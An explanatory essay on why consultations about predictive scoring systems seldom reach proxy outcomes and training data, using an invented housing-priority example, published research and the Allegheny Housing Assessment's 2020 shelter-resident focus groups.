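# Why stakeholder feedback on predictive systems misses proxy outcomes and training data, and how to reach them

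## What a predictive system assumes, and what feedback is meant to reach

A predictive system is a statistical or machine-learning model that scores people or cases by the likelihood of a future event, together with the decisions people make using the score. Judges consult such scores when deciding whom to hold before trial. Hospitals use them to spot patients developing sepsis, and welfare agencies use them to decide which cases to handle first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that more than 60% of the US population lived in places where courts used risk scores before trial by 2019. The paper counts the decisions as part of the system because a score changes nothing by itself. In one large trial of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The paper's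 argument applies equally to a simple regression and to generative AI.

Organisations that run these systems often consult stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses the system, works alongside it or receives a score from it. A caseworker, a shelter volunteer and a housing applicant are all stakeholders, but they see different parts of the process. Most of the decisions that shape a score come before any of them sees the score.

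### From a policy aim to a score

Suppose a county has 100 homes to give out and 1,000 people waiting for housing. Its council adopts a policy of housing those most at risk. A computer can't act on that policy until somebody turns it into a specific prediction task, a step researchers call problem formulation, and then builds a model for the task.

The council must first decide what people are at risk of. The risk could be assault, death from cold, or an illness that gets worse outdoors. Suppose the council chooses serious harm to health over the next year if the person stays unhoused. Serious harm is a construct, something people care about but cannot measure directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as other examples.

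The county doesn't record serious harm, but it does record emergency room visits, so the developers train the model to predict whether a person will make four or more visits in the next twelve months. That recorded event is the target variable. It is also a proxy outcome, because it stands in for a construct, serious harm. Such substitutions are common, and developers tend to choose proxies from existing records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists examples: the cost of care for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's reviews for job performance.

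The training data are the past records from which the model learns. The county takes everyone who applied between 2019 and 2022 and looks up who went on to make four visits. These are administrative data, which agencies keep while running services and here reuse for prediction. Nobody can know how often the people the county housed in those years would have gone to hospital had they stayed outside. If the developers leave them out, and the county housed the sickest first, the model learns from a healthier group than the one it will score. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in pretrial scoring, where developers usually train on released defendants because a defendant in jail has no chance to be re-arrested.

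The developers then choose the features, the pieces of information about a person that the model uses to make its prediction. Suppose they choose last year's emergency room visits, last year's jail bookings and months spent in a shelter. Training produces the weights, which set how much each feature adds to the score. In this example, a visit adds three points, a booking adds two, and every six months in a shelter adds one. These weights gave the best fit to the target variable in the old records, and a different target would have produced different ones. No official decided that a jail booking matters two-thirds as much as a trip to hospital. A man with four visits and one booking scores 14, while a woman who sleeps in her car and has no hospital visits, bookings or shelter stays scores 0.

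The cut-off, the score at which a person gets a home, comes last. Here the supply of housing sets it just below the hundredth-highest score. Where supply doesn't set the cut-off, officials have to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine learning course, advises a stricter cut-off where false alarms are harmful and a looser one where missed cases are.

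Each of these choices rests on a modelling assumption, a claim about the world that must be true for the choice to serve its purpose. Emergency room visits work as a target only if people in worse health make more of them. The 2019 to 2022 records work only if today's applicants resemble applicants from those years. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state and test such assumptions before anyone uses the resulting numbers, but Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers often make them implicitly.

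### What AUC and precision measure

Stakeholders who ask whether a model works are usually given its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who had the event above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the county checks five past applicants. Ana and Ben, who made four or more visits, had scores of 9 and 5. Carl, Dee and Eve, who made fewer, had scores of 7, 4 and 2. Pairing each of the first two with each of the other three gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, but it places Carl above Ben, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

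Precision is the share of people flagged by the model who go on to have the event. With a cut-off of 5, the county flags Ana, Carl and Ben. Two of the three had the event, so precision is 67%. With a cut-off of 7, it flags only Ana and Carl, one of whom had the event, so precision falls to 50%. The AUC is 0.83 either way, because it depends only on the ranking.

Precision also falls as the event gets rarer. Suppose a model flags 40% of the people who will have the event and 10% of those who will not. If 100 of 1,000 applicants will have it, the model flags 40 of them plus 90 others, and its precision is 31%. If only 30 will have it, the model flags 12 of them plus 97 others, and precision drops to 11%, although the model tells the two groups apart as well as before. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives approximate figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70: precision is about 70%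 when half the people have the event, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do. Pollanen is concerned about jailing defendants because of a flag that is usually wrong. In the housing case, a mistaken flag instead gives a home to one person and leaves another without one. In both cases, participants who see only the AUC cannot work out how often a flag is right.

A more basic limit is that developers calculate both figures against the target variable, so a high AUC does not answer someone who objects to that variable as a proxy. A model with an AUC of 1 would rank the county's applicants perfectly by whether they go on to make four emergency room visits, but the council still would not know whether it was housing the people at risk of serious harm. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes how developers, who cannot observe the ideal target, usually choose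 one reasonable proxy, treat it as the real target and measure performance against it. The result can depend heavily on which proxy they choose.

### Whether to have it, how to build it, how to use it

Comments on a predictive system can address three levels: whether it should exist, how developers build it, and how staff use it. In the invented county, "stop ranking people and build more homes" is about whether the system should exist. "Emergency room visits are the wrong thing to predict" and "your records miss everyone who goes to the free clinic" are about how developers build it, and "let caseworkers overrule the score" is about how staff use it. Some comments could fit more than one level. If a shelter worker complains that the score serves the county's budget, the organiser has to ask whether the worker rejects the whole system or means that hospital visits track public spending better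 than they track suffering.

The levels need separate treatment because a response at one does not resolve a complaint at another. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people who reject the overall goal will not accept a model because it advances that goal well. Objections to a system's existence are also the easiest to lose. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents about three US public systems, one for screening child welfare calls and two concerning police surveillance. In their reading, official records included questions about data handling but left out demands not to deploy. This finding rests on interpretation, and they chose the three cases for contrast, so it does not show how often such omissions happen. It is still reason enough not to treat an agency's summary of "feedback received" as a full account of what people said.

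*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. All 80 projects took input on the user interface. Eight allowed input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds, and eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. None let participants rule out AI, partly because the sample included only projects that were about AI from the start. Most projects that gathered preferences or values did so only once. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) also reports, more generally, that stakeholders are consulted in a single phase while experts keep control of the problem definition.

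Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects and found participation documented at problem formulation in 85 of them, governance in 72, data collection in 37, model training in 16 and model development in 9. Roughly two-thirds of these projects therefore involved stakeholders in setting the purpose, compared with a tenth in the other count. Sampling probably explains much of the gap, because Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, and community-led initiatives form the largest group. He also warns that the collection is not a census. Neither count is limited to systems that score people. The two counts agree closely on participation in the model itself, at around one project in ten. The 37 projects with participation in data collection may be less encouraging than they look, because volunteers who gather or label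 data have not necessarily had a chance to ask whether the records suit the purpose.

### The claim, and the complaint that goes with it

High-level feedback consists of comments on a system's general purpose, fairness or acceptability, made without seeing its specific modelling choices. Whether people give more specific feedback depends partly on the elicitation, which is how organisers draw out views, including what they show people and what they ask. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, a study of a housing score in one US county, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue that interviews, workshops and design sessions that invite high-level feedback often leave choices inside the system implicit, such as training data and proxy outcomes, so participants lack the knowledge and context to make more specific criticisms.

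Kuo and colleagues make this claim while reviewing earlier work; they did not measure it. They also call high-level feedback extremely valuable for learning what people broadly want and fear. The claim has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that organisers leave the choices unstated, which anyone can check by reading the slides and questions from a consultation. The second is that comments stay general because of this omission. Good evidence for that would show people criticising a proxy once they learn of it, and ideally compare them with similar people who never did. Comments could also stay general because participants understand what the model predicts but still think the ranking of homeless people is the thing to talk about.

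They also criticise narrow methods. An organiser can ask people to vote on how much priority an algorithm should give each group, and the answers can go almost directly into the design. But participants can then contribute only what a computer can readily process, and they may have no chance to ask whether the algorithm addresses the right problem.

Kuo and colleagues draw here on *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020), a study of school assignment in San Francisco. From 2011, families there ranked as many of the city's schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places. A council of African American parents wanted strong programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school. No ranking of the existing schools can express that request. The algorithm predicted nothing, but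 the point about input also applies to predictive systems. The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi still see a place for collecting preferences, particularly where participants have roughly equal power and resources.

An organiser in the invented county could ask a question that is too broad or too narrow. People asked "Is it fair to rank homeless people by computer?" have no reason to think about emergency rooms. But an organiser who asks "Should a hospital visit count for more than a jail booking?" has already assumed that both belong in the score.

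### Who is in a position to notice

Specific criticism from stakeholders is useful because administrative records come from encounters that developers did not witness. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case, reported by Human Rights Watch, in which software for the UK's Universal Credit benefit added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month period. A worker whose monthly £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The software calculated income rather than predicting anything, but the case shows how an assumption about records can seem harmless to developers when anyone with an ordinary payslip could see that it is false.

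The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed knew facts of this kind about housing records. County workers expected that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Others pointed out that free clinics and medical outreach teams do not keep track of patients' records. Some people avoid hospitals after bad treatment there, and one county worker thought that a person who stops turning up may be in more danger than one who keeps coming. In the invented county, visits for warmth would raise the scores of people who are not ill, and care at a free clinic would leave sick people with a score near zero. Avoidance of hospitals would be a bigger problem for the model, because a low count of visits could then be a sign of danger.

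None of this would show up in the AUC. A visit made for warmth counts as a visit in both the training data and the test data, so the model scores better if it predicts that visit correctly. The workers' testimony does not establish how many visits are of this kind. Hospital staff might be able to estimate the number, and developers could then work out how much these visits alter the ranking. Whether anyone does so depends on whether the choice of target is contestable, meaning that affected people can challenge it through a process that can change it.

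## Listing the choices that need scrutiny

People can only challenge a choice if they know that somebody made it. Before the first session, an organiser needs a written list of the choices behind the model and the assumption each one rests on. Research on how developers work suggests that they can supply part of this list if asked, and that the organiser will have to work out the rest.

### How data scientists settle on a target

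Social scientists are taught to decide what to measure before collecting data, whereas data scientists mostly start from records that somebody else collected for another purpose. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen a target variable in a past project. The interviewees weighed five criteria: validity (how well the target reflects the concept it is meant to measure), how accurately a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, whether other sites could use the same definition, and how much money and staff time it would take. A target could do well on the last four and still have little to do with what people care about.

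The interviewees were also most willing to compromise on validity. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead, but they tolerated flaws in validity when the stakes seemed low or a better target would have been expensive. Guerdan and colleagues think this is partly because performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number.

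One result is a habit the paper calls swapping. A data scientist who wanted to predict health complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. Kidney function was so closely related to the blood and urine markers already in the data that it was unclear whether the new model had found a real predictive signal. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said the problem would matter more in a clinic. Patients who saw only the finished model could not tell that the original target was a cardiovascular outcome.

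Other interviewees borrowed targets. One proposed predicting whether university applicants would achieve a grade average above 3.0 because other admissions teams had used that target. But some took great care. A data scientist working on animal health revised the definition of a disease with vets 20 to 30 times, each time looking at animals the current definition had misclassified. Another abandoned a model that predicted coeliac disease test results well, after asking how patients had got into the records. Doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, but the clinic wanted to screen everybody.

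The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and relied on the interviewees' memories. The interviews therefore show that these habits exist, but not how common they are in public agencies.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a prediction target changed during a company project. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a US company whose subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the business staff agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. The scores came as ranges, which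 overlapped between suppliers. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of financing, and the task became predicting who was above 500. The models did little better than chance on people near that score, and the company halted the project.

Each step had a practical reason. The final version could have meant that people scoring below 500 never heard from a dealer, though nobody set out to decide that. Passi and Barocas saw no explicit debate about the ethics of the change, and they don't claim that the original plan was fairer. That plan, matching people to dealers, would have followed the dealers' past preferences, while the credit-score version might have sent dealers people they used to overlook. Borrowers could reasonably have disagreed about which was better, but only if somebody had told them about both. An organiser should therefore ask which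 targets the team rejected, and why, as well as which one it kept.

### Why developers may not have a list to hand over

Developers may find it hard to name the assumptions behind such choices, even when they are willing to. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build, manage or study machine-learning systems and found that they had no shared idea of what an assumption was. Some treated assumptions as givens that had to hold before work could begin. One developer's example was that numbers can model human behaviour. Others saw assumptions as part of particular decisions about data, models or business aims, such as the decision to treat a blank field as simply empty.

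Few interviewees actively looked for assumptions. One technical lead described taking some things for granted when building a model, then questioning a feature only if the results were surprisingly good. Such a team would have no reason to re-examine a flawed proxy that produced ordinary results. Written records were also incomplete. Some interviewees noted assumptions in change logs, but another technical lead rewrote them as short, clear statements and then forgot what they were based on.

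Only one of the 22 worked in government, so the findings may not describe public agencies well. Still, an organiser who emails the developers to ask for "your assumptions" should expect a short and incomplete answer.

Mothilal and colleagues suggest writing each assumption next to the goal it supports and asking whether it concerns what the goal means, whether the chosen action is suitable, or how the action is supposed to achieve the goal. In the invented county from the previous section, the goal is to house the people most at risk of serious harm. The county assumes that serious harm means illness that needs hospital care, which is an assumption about the goal's meaning. Its assumption about suitability is that predicting emergency room visits finds these people better than asking nurses to assess them. Its assumption about how the action achieves the goal is that giving homes to the highest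 scorers will prevent the most harm.

That last assumption is easy to miss because it isn't about prediction. A person can be at high risk and still gain little from a home that comes without nursing care. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of using machine-learned predictions to make decisions about individuals, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report that they came across no problem in which prediction alone was enough to find the best intervention.

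The method of Mothilal and colleagues is a proposal, and it works only after someone has spotted the assumption. A little algebra helps people spot assumptions about the target and the training data.

### Two gaps that ordinary testing does not find

The algebra compares what the council wants to know with what the model learns. Let U be 1 if an applicant would suffer serious harm over the next year if left without a home, and 0 if not. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would make four or more emergency room visits if left without a home, and 0 if not. X is the applicant's recorded features, and S=1 marks people whose outcome is in the training data.

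The council wants E[U | X], which is the share of applicants with features X who would suffer serious harm. The model learns E[Y | X, S=1], the share of people with those features in the old records who made four visits. The difference between the two splits into two parts:

E[Y | X, S=1] − E[U | X] = (E[Y | X, S=1] − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − E[U | X])

The equation always holds because the right-hand side only subtracts E[Y | X] and adds it back. The first bracket is a records gap, which arises if people in the data visit hospital more or less often than today's applicants with the same features. The second is a proxy gap, which arises if hospital visits don't correspond to serious harm. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) discuss the same two problems, under the names population misalignment and target misalignment, in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven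 Decision-making Algorithms*.

A records gap arises when decisions depend on something the records don't contain. Suppose 100 past applicants have identical records, but 40 of them looked ill to the caseworkers. Without housing, half of those 40 would have made four visits, as would a tenth of the other 60, so the true rate is 26 in 100. Now suppose the caseworkers housed 30 of the people who looked ill, and the developers left everyone with a home out of the training data. Of the 70 people who remain, 11 made four visits, so the model learns a rate of about 16%, and the records gap is minus 10 percentage points. If the caseworkers had chosen people at random from this group, there would be no gap on average.

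To illustrate the proxy gap, suppose Frank and Gina each have a 60% chance of serious harm. Frank goes to the emergency room when he is ill, so he would have a 50% chance of reaching four visits if he were seriously harmed. Gina avoids hospitals because she was treated badly in them, so her chance would be only 10%. For simplicity, assume nobody reaches four visits without serious harm. A model that perfectly predicted the chance of reaching four visits would score Frank at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and Gina at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

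Both scores are far below 0.60. For a county that only ranks people, the problem is that the scores are too low by different amounts, which can put people in the wrong order. Hugo, for example, has a 20% chance of serious harm and uses hospitals as Frank does. He scores 0.10 and gets a home before Gina, although she is three times as likely to come to serious harm.

Testing doesn't normally reveal either gap. Like the AUC in the previous section, test results compare predictions with recorded visits, usually in old records that developers set aside before training. Everyone in those records has S=1, so the test also leaves out today's applicants. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test records are mislabelled in the same way, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the county's estimate of 0.06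 for Gina more precise.

A system can have both gaps. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model predicts to have a low accident risk. The model has a proxy gap because accidents are rare, so the developers train it to predict speeding violations instead. It also has a records gap, since nobody under 16 could previously get a licence and the youngest applicants are therefore missing from the data.

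### Five sources of bias in the target

An organiser also needs to know what causes the gaps, because different people will have noticed different causes. In their 2023 paper on proxy labels, Guerdan and colleagues describe five sources of what they call target variable bias, meaning systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in the data.

Outcome measurement error is the mismatch between construct and proxy, as with Gina's missing visits. It can affect any system. The other four arise where past decisions could change the outcome, as in housing, lending, bail and child welfare.

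Intervention effects occur because a decision changes what happens next. Many housed applicants would have made few visits because they had a home. If the county kept them in the training data, the model would learn that people like them are at low risk and would give low scores to the applicants a home would help most.

Selective labels are outcomes that appear in the data only after certain decisions. For example, a lender never learns whether a person it turned down would have repaid. Selection bias, which means that people with a recorded outcome differ from people without one because the earlier decisions were not random, makes this problem much worse. The lender can't treat the people it approved as a fair sample of everyone who applied.

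Confounding occurs when something outside the records, such as the caseworkers' impression of who looked ill, affects both the decision and the outcome. Developers can often correct for recorded differences, but not fully for an impression that nobody wrote down. Someone who worked in the housing office at the time may be the only person who knows that it affected decisions.

### The health-cost study

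The best-known example of a proxy gap comes from US hospitals, which used a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The model predicted future medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

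Unequal access to care explains the difference. According to the summary in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024), white patients were more likely to seek treatment, and so to run up costs, than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Black patients were in Gina's position, except that the measure was costs rather than visits. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against costs would not have exposed the problem. The 2019 researchers could see it because they also had data on the patients' health.

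The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same pattern. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This was a test on data, so it does not show what happened to patients afterwards. It does show that much of the disparity came from the choice of target, which the developer could change.

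### When an extra feature makes things worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, reasoning that useful information will improve the predictions and useless information will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the kitchen sink approach and show that it can fail when the target is a proxy.

Suppose a model uses the features X, and the developers consider adding another called Z. Let D be the amount by which adding Z changes a person's prediction. If both versions predict the proxy as well as their features allow, the paper's main result comes down to this:

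change in error on the true outcome = E[D²] − 2E[D × U]

Error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and U. The first term is never negative, and it grows as Z becomes more useful for predicting the proxy. The second term reduces the error only if Z tends to raise the scores of people in greater need, compared with others who have the same X. If Z is unrelated to need, or tends to raise the scores of people in less need, adding it makes the model worse at finding need, even if the model gets better at predicting the proxy. However, if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps.

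The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But the heavier policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime.

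The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from one US county. They used real data on later arrests, but nobody can observe all later crime, so they simulated it under different assumptions. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The smaller model had a higher AUC for crime when they assumed that people arrested in those areas offended less than others of the same age and record. If they instead assumed that these people offended sufficiently more, the larger model did better. They could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

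They also returned to the health-cost data, using a public version with synthetic records that approximate the originals. One model predicted costs from 150 features, including demographics and past costs. The other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size they tested, and more Black patients too. Both models still predicted costs, so stakeholders who can't change the target may still do some good by questioning the features.

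The invented county could run into the same problem if it added distance from the nearest hospital as a feature. Among people with the same number of visits last year, those who sleep near the hospital may be less ill, since each visit takes them less effort. They will probably also make more visits next year. Adding distance would then raise the AUC while shifting homes to healthier people. But if sick people deliberately stay close to the hospital, the feature might help. Outreach workers are more likely to know which is true than anyone looking at the AUC.

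### Drawing up the list

Coston and colleagues offer a set of questions that a team can use to list these choices. They avoid yes-or-no questions because a checklist of completed steps can make launching the system seem like the default. The first questions cover what the decision is meant to achieve and the criteria staff use to make it. The team then states what it would ask an oracle that could see the future. Next, it describes the outcomes in its data, identifies the people for whom those outcomes would differ from the oracle's answer, and explains whether each outcome is recorded whichever decision is made. Later, the team gives evidence that the features are relevant and describes any differences between the people in the data and the people the model will score.

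Their sample answers concern a child welfare hotline, whose staff would ask the oracle whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The hotline's data might include later calls about the same child and removals from home. Data on later calls cover every family, but poor families and families of colour are the subject of more calls at the same level of risk. Removals are recorded only for families that the agency investigated, so predicting removals instead of calls would leave outcomes missing for the other families. These answers are hypothetical, and Coston and colleagues leave the detailed wording of the questions to future work with stakeholders and practitioners.

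Guerdan and colleagues recommend a related thought experiment, the Oracle Test, which asks people to imagine that the model predicts its target perfectly and to say what would still worry them. People don't need statistics to answer, so an organiser can ask shelter residents as easily as developers. In the county, the question would be, "If we knew exactly who would go to the emergency room four times next year, would we know who needs a home most?"

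Worksheets can also help earlier, when a team is deciding whether an idea is worth building. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, reviewed 774 AI applications, 261 of them cases of harm, and condensed the risks into seven three-by-three grids. A team writes down what task the system supports, what it infers and what data it uses. The team then compares the performance it can realistically expect with what the task requires and with the severity of likely errors, and asks whether the system will work worse for some groups. Supporting grids cover data quality, important factors missing from the data, how often users expect errors, and how easily someone can detect and correct them.

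The grids on data quality and missing factors are the most useful for listing assumptions. Saxena and colleagues compare two fraud-detection products from Thomson Reuters. One used fairly clean data on financial transactions, and a professional could review a payment that it froze. The other assessed benefit applications using less reliable data from public records, social media and credit reports, and a mistake could make someone lose their income. An organiser therefore has reason to be wary of the claim that a method "already works" somewhere else. The researchers tried the grids on systems whose histories they already knew, so it isn't clear how well a team would do with a new idea. The grids can also show that poor data matter, but not which records are wrong.

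The checklist below applies these methods to the invented county. Each assumption is a statement that could be false. The third column lists people who might know from experience that it is false, and the last column lists what would help to check it.

| Choice | Assumption | Who could know it is false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define risk as serious harm to health within a year | Other dangers, such as assault, matter less or affect the same people | Unhoused people, shelter staff, women's refuges | Records of deaths and assaults among past applicants; a stated decision by the council |
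| Predict emergency room visits | Equally sick people make about the same number of visits | People who avoid hospitals, free clinic staff, street medical teams | Health assessments of a sample of applicants, compared with their visits |
| Set the threshold at four visits in twelve months | People with three visits are in less danger, and harm shows up within a year | Emergency doctors and nurses, outreach workers | New rankings with other thresholds and periods, showing how many of the 100 homes change hands |
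| Use applicants from 2019 to 2022 | The pandemic did not change who applied or who went to hospital | Intake workers, hospital managers | A comparison with recent applicants; a test on the latest full year |
| Leave housed applicants out of the training data | Past decisions about homes used only information in the records | Caseworkers from those years | Old case notes; interviews about how staff chose between similar people |
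| Count no hospital record as no visit | The county has matched people to the right records, and they used only local hospitals | People who use more than one name, records clerks, hospitals in nearby counties | A hand check of a sample, with the applicants' consent |
| Include jail bookings as a feature | Among otherwise similar people, a booking is a sign of greater need | People with past bookings, public defenders, outreach workers | Rankings with and without bookings, checked against the health assessments |
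| Leave out where people sleep | The other features already reflect the danger of sleeping in a car or outdoors | People who sleep in cars or outdoors, street medical teams | Health assessments of people in different sleeping places who have the same score |
| Give homes to the highest scorers | A home prevents the most harm for these people | Housing support workers, tenants who had high scores | Follow-up of housed people and a fair comparison group |

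Much of this evidence has to come from outside the training data, and some will be expensive to collect. Health assessments appear in three rows, so one sample of a few hundred applicants could serve several purposes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly suggest that even if developers can't measure the true outcome for enough people to train a model, a smaller group may be enough to check which features help.

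When no one can collect the evidence, developers can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. For example, they might assume that half of the seriously ill people who use free clinics never reach four visits, and then recalculate who would get a home. If two of the 100 homes would go to different people, the council may decide to accept the uncertainty, but if 30 would, the assumption needs to be on the agenda.

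The third column also works as a draft guest list. If only current shelter residents and county managers attend the session, they may not know how caseworkers chose between applicants in 2020. The organiser can invite a former caseworker or accept that the session won't test that row. Some rows will stay incomplete because the developers can't remember why they made a choice. These rows should stay on the list, with a note that the reason is missing, because participants may otherwise treat the choice as a settled fact.

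## A consultation examined: the Allegheny Housing Assessment in 2020

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far fewer places in long-term housing programmes than eligible homeless people. In 2019, about 800 places became available, while more than 2,000 households were eligible. Since 28 August 2020, the county's Department of Human Services has ranked applicants with a predictive system, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The department consulted shelter residents before the launch and published its question guide, findings and replies, so an outsider can trace one resident's objection from the session where it was raised to documents the county was still issuing in 2026.

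### How the score works

The tool launched with three target variables, each covering the 12 months after someone asks for housing: a booking into the county jail, a psychiatric inpatient stay, and four or more emergency room visits. All three are proxy outcomes. *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) states that they "serve as indicators of harm" for people who stay unhoused.

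Researchers at Auckland University of Technology built the tool. The Centre for Social Data Analytics paper *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) describes three separate models, one for each outcome, trained on 5,531 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017. The county's records supplied more than 370 features for each adult, covering jail, courts, child welfare, shelters and publicly funded health care. One feature was the number of emergency room visits in the past year, so the tool used past visits to help predict future ones. The paper defines the emergency room outcome as more than four visits, while the FAQ says four or more, so a person with exactly four visits would count only under the FAQ's definition.

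Each model sorts people into 20 equal bands by risk. The top band earns five points, bands 18 and 19 earn four, 15 to 17 earn three, 10 to 14 earn two, 5 to 9 earn one, and the rest earn none. The tool adds up the points from the three models, then divides everyone by total into ten equal groups, scored from 1 to 10. A man in the top band for jail and for emergency room visits, but in the bottom band for psychiatric stays, gets 10 points. A woman in band 12 for all three gets 6. Someone in band 4 for all three gets no points, even if they sleep somewhere dangerous.

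The researchers considered a single model to predict whether any of the events would happen. They rejected it because it would have favoured people at risk of the most common event, emergency room visits. Instead, they gave each outcome the same number of points, so a high risk of jail counts as much as a high risk of a psychiatric stay. That is a judgement about which harms matter, and a shelter resident could have an opinion on it without knowing any statistics.

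Staff combine the score with eligibility rules and other priorities, such as chronic homelessness, and a staff member makes the final referral.

### How the developers chose the outcomes

Ideally the researchers would have predicted either chronic homelessness or the harms that housing is meant to prevent. They tried three measures of future homelessness, using records of shelter stays and street outreach, but these models were less accurate, and the people they ranked highest were no more likely to die than anyone else. The researchers also decided against predicting death, because only about 1.5% of the adults in the data died within a year and because the researchers did not know how staff should tell someone about such a prediction. They still used deaths as an outside check on the other models.

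They then had four candidate outcomes, the three the county adopted and contact with substance use services. This contact was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the others, but the researchers dropped it. People with scores in the top tenth of that model were 1.53 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.78), so there may have been no difference. The researchers also argued that a person in treatment is at least getting help, whereas a jail booking is simply a bad outcome.

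The argument about treatment is more convincing than the mortality figures. The jail model's ratio was 1.82, with an interval from 1.05 to 3.15, and at a death rate of 1.5% the comparison involved only about 65 deaths, so the data can't show that jail bookings are the better proxy. Still, the researchers gave up their most predictable outcome because they doubted that it measured harm. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed were more willing to accept a weaker measure in exchange for predictability.

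The county also commissioned a review from the consultancy Eticas, which gives a different reason for the change. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) write in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* that the developers removed substance use services in 2019 because including them as an outcome reduced accuracy, although the reviewers also mention the concern about treatment. Either way, the three remaining outcomes were in place before the department held its first focus group. The reviewers report that the developers had drawn on published research, expert advice and local data, and discussed their approach with researchers in two workshops. The department had shown early modelling results to housing providers in December 2018 and to the county's homelessness board a month later, about a year before it met shelter residents.

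### What facilitators asked shelter residents

The department held five focus groups between 23 January and 25 February 2020, with 29 people from four shelters. Two groups were for single adults and people experiencing chronic homelessness, two for young people and one for families. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), the sessions lasted 90 minutes and participants received a $15 gift card. Department staff wrote the questions, with advice from a local foundation, and ran the sessions themselves. The consent form said that leaving would not affect anyone's services. It also said that the interviewer had a legal duty to report suspected abuse, which may have made some parents careful about what they said.

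The facilitation guide presents the change as a new way of collecting information. Instead of asking applicants about their lives, staff would use data the county already had from homelessness, mental health, substance abuse, criminal justice and child welfare services. According to the guide, both methods produce a score to show who is "at most risk of harmful experiences in the future". It does not name the three outcomes that defined those experiences. Facilitators also had a handout and a visual aid, so the guide alone does not show whether participants learned what the tool predicted.

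The main questions were about the assessment process. Facilitators asked what worked well in the current process, what might be better or worse in the new one, and what people wanted to hear when they called the housing service. An additional question was about how they felt about the county using information from their past services. If participants needed prompting, facilitators could suggest that the new process would mean fewer sensitive questions, shorter calls and better identification of people at highest risk. They could also suggest drawbacks, such as people feeling less in control or wanting to tell their story in more detail. None of the questions covered which harms should count, or whether a person's use of services was a good sign of harm.

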